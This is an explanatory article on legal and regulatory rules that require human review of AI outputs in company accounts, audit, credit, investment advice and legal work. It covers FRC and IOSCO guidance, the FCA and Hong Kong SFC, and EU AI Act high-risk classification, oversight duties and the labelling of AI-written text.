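# Rules requiring human validation of AI outputs in financial reporting and regulated advice

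## What human validation means and which kinds of rule require it

Human validation means that a competent person checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it and accepts responsibility for the result. Laws, regulators' rules and professional codes call for it, with varying wording and force, in company accounts, audits, lending, investment advice and legal work. In most of these fields, a named person or an authorised firm was accountable for the documents involved long before software could draft them. Generative AI, which produces text and other content in response to prompts, has made it easy to produce these documents without anyone thinking them through.

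Suppose a company carries a factory in its books at £10 million. Under accounting standards it must write the factory down if the factory will not bring in that much and no buyer would pay that much for it. A finance manager asks an AI tool for a cash-flow forecast, and the tool, working from the sales contracts, predicts net receipts of £1.5 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, those receipts are worth about £10.07 million today, so the accounts show no loss. But the tool has missed a letter ending one large contract, and its written explanation reads as well as it would if the forecast were right. The correct figure is £1.2 million a year, which is worth about £8.05 million today, so the company should have reported a loss of nearly £2 million.

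Someone should catch errors in AI output before the accounts are published. The rules differ on who must check (the manager, the firm that built the tool, or the directors who approve the accounts), when they must do it, and whether they must compare the output with the underlying contracts or only judge whether the forecast makes sense.

### Validation and oversight

Human oversight is the wider ability of people to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. It does not have to involve checking each output. A company could track its forecasting tool's error rate and give someone the authority to switch it off, yet still publish a forecast that nobody had read. Conversely, a manager may check every line of a forecast but have no power over the tool.

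The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, makes a similar distinction. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), "review" means examining a tool's final output, while "oversight" covers what people do while the tool is still running, such as looking at intermediate results or authorising its next action. The FRC wrote the guidance for technical teams in audit firms, so it does not govern the finance manager, but it describes a check in unusual detail. The reviewer needs enough expertise to spot a deficiency. She checks whether the output is fit for its intended use, complete, accurate and consistent, both internally and with what she knows of the business. She may also have to form her own view, by reading the source behind an AI summary or by listing the risks herself and comparing her list with the tool's. How far she goes is a matter of professional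 judgement and depends on the risk that remains after testing and training and on the harm a missed error would do.

On that approach, reading the forecast for sense would probably not do. Someone has to open the contracts file.

The web version of the same guidance is an AI output that no human has validated. An AI tool converted it from a PDF, and a warning at the top states that "No human verification has been conducted of the converted content" and directs readers to the original for the official text. The FRC can publish an unverified copy for convenience because the verified original is also available, but readers of a company's published accounts have no separate verified copy to consult.

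### Why AI output is hard to check

A hallucination is information that the model has made up. The FRC lists it alongside omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies as faults of large language models, the systems behind most generative text tools. In the forecast, a hallucination might be a renewal clause that no contract contains, and the missed letter is an omission. Describing a sales target as a customer's commitment would be a distortion, and drawing a ten-year growth rate from one good quarter would be faulty reasoning. If the total in the text differs from the total in the table, that is an inconsistency, which a careful reader can find from the forecast alone. Finding the invented clause requires checking the contract. The omission is harder to find because nothing in the forecast prompts anyone to look for it.

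Ordinary software is more predictable than generative AI. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer each time, and an accountant who has tested the formula need not test it again for every set of figures. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' bulletins, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, draws this contrast in a 2026 paper. Traditional software follows rules that its developers specify, which gives a stronger guarantee of how it will behave, whereas nobody can fully specify or anticipate a generative system's behaviour before deployment. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days. A generative system's good forecast last quarter is therefore some evidence that this quarter's will be good, but weaker evidence than a tested formula provides.

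The fluency of AI-generated text also makes its errors harder to spot. The FRC explains that language models reproduce statistical patterns in language without understanding what they write, so a passage can be coherent and wrong. It wants firms to warn staff that a tool may sound confident when it is mistaken. A manager reviewing a trainee's draft can look harder where a sentence is clumsy or a figure has too many qualifications. AI-generated text has few such signs, or has them in the wrong places, so the manager must either check everything equally closely, which comes close to doing the work again, or trust the whole draft.

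Technical measures help somewhat with hallucination. Developers can have the system retrieve relevant documents and work from those (retrieval-augmented generation), or make it cite a source for every statement, which gives the reviewer something to check against. According to Mondaq, IOSCO believes these techniques do not fully eliminate the problem.

Human reviewers can be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and miss its errors. Psychologists have studied this bias in experiments since the 1990s. IOSCO says human oversight is widely considered effective, but warns that overseers may be prone to automation bias and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It wants firms to consider whether the overseer knows the system's design and limits, and whether anyone is accountable for the oversight.

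Agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy, make the chain longer. An agentic version of the forecasting tool might find the contracts, choose a growth rate, run the calculation, draft the note and post the result to the ledger. The FRC describes how a small error in one component can grow as other components process it, and how a system can drift from its goal as it compresses earlier instructions to save space. Someone who reads only the finished note sees none of this. The FRC is therefore interested in control points, where an agent must stop for a person's decision. But that person may misunderstand the task or defer to the machine, and the FRC counts the resulting bad decisions among the causes of deficient output.

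### Three kinds of requirement

Rules about people and AI fall into three kinds, which firms can easily confuse because all three are called "human oversight".

A **design duty** obliges someone to build or set up a system so that people can oversee it. The main example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, must be designed so that people can oversee how they function. This duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus Regulation, amended the Act, and the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for the products in Annex I. Even once the duty applies, a provider could meet it with good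 displays and a working stop control, whether or not anybody reads a given output.

A **checking duty** requires a person to review an output before anyone uses it. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) imposed one on the firms it licenses in a circular of November 2024. Clifford Chance's *SFC circular to licensed corporations on use of generative AI* (2024) says that, for high-risk uses of language models, a firm must have a human in the loop to review the output before it reaches the user. According to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, the review is for factual accuracy, and high-risk uses include investment advice and research for clients. The same article says the SFC accepts that a blanket requirement may be impractical for some activities, such as the surveillance of communications.

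A **responsibility rule** determines who is responsible for a result, regardless of how they or their machines produced it. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance, whether they built the AI system or bought it. The firm may check every output, a sample or none, but it remains responsible for the result. It can therefore match its checks to the risk and adapt them as technology changes. The objection is that enforcement comes late. If errors seldom come to light, a firm can check too little for years without consequences for itself, while its customers bear the losses.

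In the factory forecast example, a design duty would fall on the maker of the tool, a checking duty on the finance manager or her employer, and a responsibility rule on the directors. Human validation, as defined above, means both checking the output and accepting responsibility for it, but a rule can require only one of these.

### IOSCO's four levels of human involvement

On 25 May 2026 IOSCO published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, which its Fintech Task Force developed over two years (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, 2026). Mondaq sets out the toolkit's scale of human involvement, and the table applies it to the forecast.

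| Level | What the AI system can do | The factory forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in control | It cannot act on its output; a person uses the output or ignores it | The tool drafts a forecast. The manager copies it into the accounts, rewrites it or throws it away |
| Human in the loop | It acts only if a person approves | The tool has the entry ready and posts it when the manager clicks "approve" |
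| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The tool posts the entry at noon on Friday unless the manager has stopped it |
| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement | The tool posts the entry, and people may first see it in the finished accounts |

The scale measures who can stop an output, not how closely anyone checks it. A manager "in control" can paste the forecast into the accounts unread, and one "in the loop" can approve forty entries in a minute. When the manager moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop", outputs take effect unless she objects. If she is ill on Friday, the forecast goes into the ledger just as if she had studied and approved it.

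IOSCO does not prescribe a level of human involvement, which is one of three factors a supervisor may use to judge risk. The others are the nature and complexity of the system and the potential harm to clients, markets and the firm. A tool that sorts incoming post might reasonably run with a person on the loop, but that arrangement would be harder to defend when the output is a figure that determines whether a company reports a £2 million loss.

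Firms still seem to use AI mostly in the ways listed near the top of the table. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey, published in October 2026, in which 86 per cent of 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. These figures describe only the firms that replied.

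The terms for human oversight are not standard. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) use three models, human in command, in the loop and on the loop. The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 has five levels of autonomy, which Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* describes as running from "operator" to "observer". Regulators also define "human in the loop" differently. The FRC includes anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs, so a person who only sets an agent's goal may qualify. Under IOSCO's definition, that person qualifies only if the agent also waits for approval before it acts. A firm's promise to keep "a human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless the firm says which definition it is using.

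### The legal force of each type of instrument

The consequences of ignoring an instruction such as "a person must review the output" depend on whether it appears in a statute or a leaflet.

**Statute** ranks highest. An Act of Parliament, or an EU regulation such as the AI Act, binds everyone within its scope and sets out the consequences of a breach, which may be a fine, a criminal penalty, liability to the injured party or the invalidity of the decision. A regulator can waive a statutory requirement only if the statute gives it that power.

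**Regulators' rules** bind the firms a regulator supervises. The regulator makes them under powers granted by statute. Most FCA rules create binding obligations, according to the FCA's *Reader's Guide* (2024) to its Handbook, and a firm that breaks one may face enforcement action and an action for damages. The Handbook also contains evidential provisions, which are not binding in their own right. Where the provision so states, complying with it tends to establish compliance with the rule it relates to, and failing to comply tends to establish a breach of that rule.

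**Binding professional codes** apply to individuals through their membership of a profession or their licence to practise. An accountant who breaks one faces disciplinary proceedings, which can end in a reprimand, a fine or exclusion from the profession. The code does not bind her employer if it is an ordinary trading company. Losing a licence may harm a person more than many statutory fines would.

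**Court practice rules** bind the parties and lawyers in proceedings, and the court enforces them, often in the same case as the breach. It may refuse a document, order the offender to pay costs, refer a lawyer to the professional regulator or, in serious cases, treat the conduct as contempt. Neither professional codes nor court rules simply outrank the other, because they govern different relationships, and one unchecked filing can breach both.

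**Non-binding guidance** ranks lowest, and a firm cannot breach it as such. A firm can comply with an FCA rule without following the Handbook guidance on it, but if it follows general guidance in the circumstances that the guidance contemplates, the FCA will treat it as having complied with the rule. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the good practices and areas for improvement the FCA published on 19 October 2026 create no new regulatory expectations, but it advises firms to review their AI policies against them because a supervisor may well ask. IOSCO's toolkit is even further from binding firms, because IOSCO addresses it to supervisors. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive.

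Guidance can still matter a good deal when a binding standard backs it. The FRC's advice on testing AI tools refers to ISQM (UK) 1, which requires audit firms to run a quality management system that gives reasonable assurance that their work meets professional standards. A firm may disregard the advice, but if a hallucinated figure then gets through to an audit opinion, the firm will have to show in some other way that its system met ISQM (UK) 1.

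A rule's legal force does not depend on how much detail it gives about checking AI outputs. The FRC explains how to review an AI output, but only in guidance for auditors. Directors of a UK company are responsible under statute for the accounts they approve and can be criminally liable if they knew the accounts were defective, but the statute does not explain how to check an AI-generated forecast.

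## The EU AI Act: which financial and legal systems are high-risk and what oversight they need

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, so a firm has to classify a tool before it knows whether the requirement applies. Software that scores people for credit, prices their life insurance or appraises their work is usually high-risk, but most of the software used by accountants, auditors, tax advisers and lawyers is not.

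The Act deals with classification briefly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026, covers it much more fully. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow the draft. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet, so the draft's examples may still change.

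### Classification under Article 6

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and seldom matters in finance or law. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which is exhaustive and spans eight areas, including employment, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Annex III does not list AI forecasts used in company accounts, although a forecast that hides a loss could mislead many investors.

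To classify a system under Article 6(2), its provider works through four questions:

1. Is it an AI system at all? The definition requires a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, so some automated tools fall outside the Act.
2. Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III?
3. If so, does it perform only a minor task of a kind that Article 6(3) exempts?
4. Does it profile people? A system that does so cannot benefit from the exemption.

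A system's intended purpose is the use the provider has planned for it, as stated in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service.

### Credit and insurance

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. Either function is enough, so a credit agency's scoring system is covered even if the agency only sells the scores and a bank makes the lending decisions.

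A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The European Commission therefore treats a tool that assesses companies from their balance sheets as outside the entry, even if the lender also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan. Sole traders are natural persons, but the Commission also excludes a tool that scores an unincorporated business if it uses only business data. This distinction is hard to draw because a sole trader usually owes the debts of the business personally.

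The Commission also limits the entry to essential services. It includes mortgages, ordinary loans, credit lines and bank accounts, and excludes share purchases, margin trading, premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel. Point 5(b) does not state this limit, although the heading above it refers to essential services, so a court could take a different view. A system that scores applicants for both mortgages and travel loans is still high-risk, because one high-risk use is enough.

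Fraud detection is the only express exception to point 5(b). A tool whose main purpose is to detect fraud, such as one that spots forged payslips, is outside point 5(b) even if its output later feeds the credit assessment. Anti-money-laundering systems do not qualify for this exception, but they are outside point 5(b) anyway unless the provider has linked them to credit scoring and also intends them for that use.

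The Commission also excludes systems that value collateral, monitor existing loans, handle complaints or classify customers to judge whether a product suits them. A system that only sets interest rates is excluded too, but one that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is not. Annex III has no separate entry for investment advice, so a robo-adviser, which recommends investments automatically, will not normally be high-risk.

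Many banks use internal ratings of their borrowers to calculate how much capital they must hold, and a system that does only this is not high-risk. But under EU banking law, banks are also expected to give those ratings a real part in lending decisions, so they have a reason to use one system for both purposes. A system used for both is high-risk, whichever purpose is the main one. If a bank runs two systems and the capital model just provides input to the scoring tool, only the scoring tool is high-risk. Whether a bank has one system or two must be decided case by case, and the bank will need to be able to show where one ends and the other begins.

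Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. The Commission reads this as covering a system that does either. It includes private long-term care insurance, personal pension products and the life cover that often accompanies a mortgage, but excludes motor and home insurance. Claims handling is also out of scope, even though a wrongly rejected claim may hurt a customer more than a high premium would. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, so an insurer can keep fraud detection out of scope only if it runs as a separate system.

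### Employment

Professional firms are most likely to encounter Annex III as employers. Point 4(a) covers AI systems used for recruitment and selection. Point 4(b) covers those used to make decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor or evaluate performance. Both points apply to self-employed people as well as employees.

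Several of the European Commission's examples come from professional services. A law firm's system that allocates client matters among associates is high-risk if it scores the associates on billing hours, turnaround times and how quickly they answer emails. A system that ranks outside lawyers by response time and in-house counsel's ratings also falls within point 4(b). A system that assigns work only by availability or a required professional qualification does not.

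Whether a tool is high-risk can depend on who sees its output. A tool that warns a worker of a possible mistake, and tells nobody else, is not high-risk if the employer does not use it to press workers to produce more. For example, an audit firm might have a tool that tells an auditor she has left a working paper incomplete. If the firm starts sending the warnings to her manager and counting them in her annual appraisal, the tool becomes a system for evaluating staff. A system that a firm uses only to meet an outside legal duty, such as logging transactions under market abuse rules, is also not high-risk, but this exclusion ends if the firm also uses the system to judge its employees.

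### Courts, arbitrators and lawyers

Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Tools that draft judgments or suggest how precedents apply to the facts of a case are high-risk. A keyword search engine for cases is generally not high-risk, because it does no legal reasoning.

The same drafting software can be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when the lawyers in the case do. The European Commission reasons that parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of a judicial authority, so tools intended for attorneys preparing court documents fall outside the high-risk entry. This leaves a gap that court rules and professional duties have to fill, because a court may rely on an invented precedent in a lawyer's submission.

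A forensic accountant who serves as an expert witness and uses AI to analyse a company's books may be acting on the court's behalf if the court appointed her, but not if one of the parties hired her.

Point 8(a) also covers arbitrators, because their awards bind the parties. Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, so it is not covered unless the procedure produces legal effects for at least one party. A provider of legal drafting software therefore has to consider whether it is selling to law firms, arbitrators or both.

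### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, reasoning that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

| Condition | An example that qualifies | What does not qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Ranking documents or marking them as useful |
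| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a manager's finished promotion report | Producing a substantially different conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for inconsistency | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| A preparatory task | Giving an official the general legal provisions on a benefit | Recommending a decision on a particular claim |

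The third condition also requires "proper human review" before the system's findings can replace or influence an earlier human assessment. The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review of the evidence behind that assessment, so accepting the system's alert would not be enough.

None of the conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as work performance, economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring of individuals is profiling, so point 5(b) systems will hardly ever be exempt. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from the result.

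The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can penalize it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts income from payslips, another calculates a debt ratio and a third recommends whether to lend, the Commission would assess them together as one credit system. It applies the same approach to agentic systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Elsewhere, the draft is worded less carefully, and a component seems to lose the exemption merely because it belongs to an agentic system. The first, narrower reading is more plausible, since an agent that books meetings and files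 invoices has no Annex III purpose for its components to serve.

### Why a human reviewer does not remove high-risk status

According to the European Commission, requiring a person to approve every output does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it to show that its system is not high-risk. A mortgage-scoring tool therefore stays high-risk even if a loan officer makes every decision.

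In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person is supposed to review each file, but recruiters may exclude the high-risk applicants before anyone opens theirs. In another, someone formally oversees drivers' pay on a ride-hailing platform, but in practice the algorithm sets it and appeals rarely succeed. If a nominal reviewer were enough to avoid high-risk classification, both systems would be exempt from the duties meant to make human review effective.

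Human involvement can still help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, and some of the draft's examples depend heavily on it. A tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports herself. A chatbot that answers her legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk because its answers bear directly on the outcome, even though she remains responsible for the decision.

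Once a system is exempt, the high-risk duties on providers and deployers no longer apply to it. The summarising tool is exempt on the assumption that the official reads the reports, but Article 26 then does not require her employer to train her to do so or give her the time.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly a design duty, and falls on the provider. Depending on the risk and the circumstances, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the person overseeing it to:

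- understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Nothing in this list requires anyone to examine each output. To address automation bias, a provider has to help the overseer stay aware that she may trust the system too much, but Article 14 does not set a test of whether she catches its errors. A warning on the screen might be enough, though an authority could reasonably ask for more where the system makes recommendations about people's loans or jobs.

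Article 14 requires people to verify particular outputs only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A bank or accounting firm that compares a new client's face with their passport photograph is only verifying the client's identity, so it does not need two reviewers.

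Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a junior credit officer may recognise a bad score but be unable to overturn it. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if the system may present a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

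Article 26 does not impose a general duty to check outputs either, but the provider's instructions can create a duty to check. Article 14 allows a provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions for a credit tool require an officer to compare every refusal with the application file, a bank that skips the comparison breaches its duty to follow them. Providers worried about their own liability may well write such instructions, so customers should read them before buying.

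Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and anyone deploying a credit system under point 5(b) or an insurance system under point 5(c). The assessment must identify who could be harmed and how, and describe how human oversight will work. A private employer using a staff appraisal tool does not normally have to do one.

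For most kinds of Annex III system, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A lender would find it hard to answer if its loan officer had accepted the system's output without reviewing it. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and it is separate from the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

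Financial institutions can meet some of these duties through governance arrangements that financial services law already requires. For instance, a bank that complies with its internal governance rules satisfies the AI Act's duty to monitor a system, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. If the bank is a provider, complying with those rules can also satisfy most of the requirement for a quality management system. It still has to assign oversight to suitable people, and the systems it builds must meet Article 14.

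### Four tools in a professional services firm

Suppose a firm in Dublin offers audit, tax and consulting services. It has developed four AI tools.

| Tool | Relevant entry | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An anomaly detector that flags unusual entries in audit clients' ledgers | None | Not high-risk |
| A research assistant that finds and summarises tax law for the firm's advisers | None | Not high-risk |
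| A scoring tool that a bank will use for mortgage applicants | Point 5(b) | High-risk |
| An appraisal tool that rates staff on chargeable hours, deadlines and client feedback | Point 4(b) | High-risk |

The anomaly detector examines a company's transactions, and Annex III has no entry for that. Auditors who use it to look for fraud are not acting as law enforcers either. The European Commission gives the similar example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf to meet its own legal obligations, so its system does not fall under the law enforcement entries. The detector could become high-risk if a client bought it to rate the reliability of its bookkeepers.

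If an adviser used the tax research assistant to write a client's appeal to a tax tribunal, the assistant would still fall outside point 8(a), because the client is a party to the case. If the firm sold it to the tribunal to help judges apply tax law to the facts, it would be covered.

The mortgage tool is high-risk because it evaluates individuals' finances, and no exemption is available because it profiles them. If the firm markets the tool under its own name, it is the provider and must design the tool to meet Article 14. The bank is the deployer and must appoint competent overseers and assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. If the bank commissions the tool and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider as well, so the contract should state whose system it is.

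The firm is both provider and deployer of the appraisal tool. It cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having partners sign off the ratings, because point 4(b) also covers decisions that people formally make but base largely on the system's output. The firm could use AI to tidy the wording of appraisals that managers have already completed. The Commission treats a consultancy's tool of that kind as exempt if it does not change the ratings or recommendations.

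Of the firm's tools, only the two it uses in its professional work fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III focuses mainly on decisions that affect individuals' access to work, money, services or justice, whereas audit and tax work mostly concerns a client's records and legal position. An error in that work can still cost investors or taxpayers a great deal. The duty to check these tools therefore has to come from professional standards and the rules for accounts, audits and tax.

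### Dates, existing systems and fines

The Omnibus Regulation, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the Omnibus did not weaken the core requirements.

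One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. A provider that follows these technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records only one published standard, on quality management, with the others still in development. But the new dates are fixed, so providers may have to design their oversight measures without a finished standard.

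A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, the assessment is made for each type and model. A bank that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14. A competitor that installs the same unchanged model in January 2028 would apparently be exempt too, but a model that first reaches the market that month would have to comply at once. For scoring tools that are also part of a bank's capital model, the European Commission uses banking law's definition of a material change to help judge which changes are significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

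A provider or deployer that breaches its main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, the limits are €35 million and 7 per cent. In both cases, the lower of the two figures applies to smaller businesses. The €15 million tier does not list Articles 27 and 86, so national law seems to set the penalties for breaching them.

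### What remains unclear

The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably begins in December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the classification rules for Annex III do not apply until then. A rejected borrower might try to argue that the right already applies, since the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

For existing systems, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a significant change in design. Suppliers of generative AI often replace the underlying model within months. Systems already in use would soon lose their exemption if every replacement counted as significant, but a tool could change completely and remain outside the Act if none did.

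General-purpose assistants are the hardest systems to classify. Suppose a loan officer pastes a customer's bank statements into a chatbot and asks whether the customer is likely to repay a mortgage. If the chatbot's documentation presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat credit assessment as part of its intended purpose, particularly where that use is foreseeable. The chatbot would then be high-risk, and its supplier would have to comply with Article 14. Terms of service that forbid credit assessment would not change this if the advertising encouraged it.

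The Commission wants to stop suppliers from profiting from uses they formally disclaim. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it is a stretch to infer that a provider intends its system to assess mortgages because it didn't rule that use out. Read literally, the draft could make many of the AI assistants now on office computers high-risk.

If the supplier has clearly and consistently excluded credit assessment, the bank may be responsible instead. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule makes sense for a bank that builds a lending process around the chatbot. It is much less clear that one officer's question, perhaps asked against the bank's policy, changes the chatbot's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article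 25. Until it publishes them, a bank would be wise to tell its staff which uses of an assistant are off limits and to check whether they comply.

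## The EU AI Act: when human review removes the duty to label AI-written text

Article 50 of the AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers many of the accounting, tax and legal tools that Annex III leaves out. It is meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system or reading something that one has written. A firm that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 therefore does not require human review, since the firm can label the text instead.

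The main aid to reading Article 50 is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. They are final, unlike the draft on high-risk systems, but neither document is binding.

### Chatbots and machine-readable marks

Articles 50(1) and 50(2) place duties on providers. A professional firm is a provider if it builds its own tool, or if it modifies someone else's and puts it into service under its own name.

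Under Article 50(1), the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. A chatbot on a tax firm's website has to make this clear by the first exchange. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, but it expects reminders where users are more likely to be confused, such as in financial advice, insurance and legal assistance. An AI agent that writes to people must also disclose whom it is acting for.

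Human review can remove this duty too. If an adviser has an AI tool draft a reply to a client, reviews it properly and sends it herself, the client is dealing with her, so nobody has to tell the client about the tool. But the firm cannot skip the notice just because an employee could have stepped in.

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect it. The duty covers summaries and substantial rewriting, but not grammar corrections or translations. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can comply. In a Word or PDF file, the provider adds digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata, so the watermark is enough. Plain text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English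 words) needs neither.

The exemption for business tools applies only if the output is strictly technical, a limited number of professionals inside the organisation will see it, and nobody intends to share it outside. An in-house tool that drafts client letters does not qualify because the letters leave the firm.

Human review does not affect machine-readable marks. A company might publish a reviewed annual report with no visible label, and an analyst with the right detection tool could still find the mark of the AI system that drafted it.

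### Which texts need a label

Article 50(4) places the labelling duty on the deployer, the firm that decides how to use the AI system. The employee who types the prompt is not a separate deployer. A company that commissions an agency and leaves it to decide whether to use AI is not the deployer either. The Commission's example is an advertisement, but the same reasoning would make a public relations agency responsible for labelling a press release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026) therefore advises clients to review their contracts with agencies and distributors.

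The duty applies when a firm uses AI to write or alter a text and publishes it to inform people about "matters of public interest". According to the Commission, a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private correspondence and text on a company's intranet do not count as published. The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so the duty does not cover ordinary product descriptions.

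The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to cover matters that are relevant to society, locally or more widely, and that deserve public debate or scrutiny. Its list includes any economic or financial development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. Read broadly, that could include most business news.

A firm outside the EU can be a deployer under the Act if it foresees that people in the EU will use the AI output. A British company that directs its results to investors in Frankfurt would therefore need to consider the labelling duty.

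Where a label is necessary, Bontcheva and colleagues propose that the deployer put the letters "AI" near the headline or at the top of the text. The deployer can use a free EU icon and may label only the parts that the AI system wrote or changed. They point out that the label indicates the text's origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

The exception for human review covers text only. If a company publishes a video in which a realistic AI-generated copy of its chief executive presents the results, the video is a deep fake and needs a label, even if the executive approved every word.

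### What counts as human review

To be exempt from labelling, a text must have undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. Together these conditions amount to human validation, although the reviewer need not be the one who holds editorial responsibility.

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. This should at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone with authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds actually uses it. Article 50(4) requires only one of the two, but the choice makes little difference because the Commission expects fact-checking under both.

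A spelling check does not qualify as human review, and neither does a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content. A firm cannot rely on a second AI system to do the review, or on an editorial policy that nobody applies. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies.

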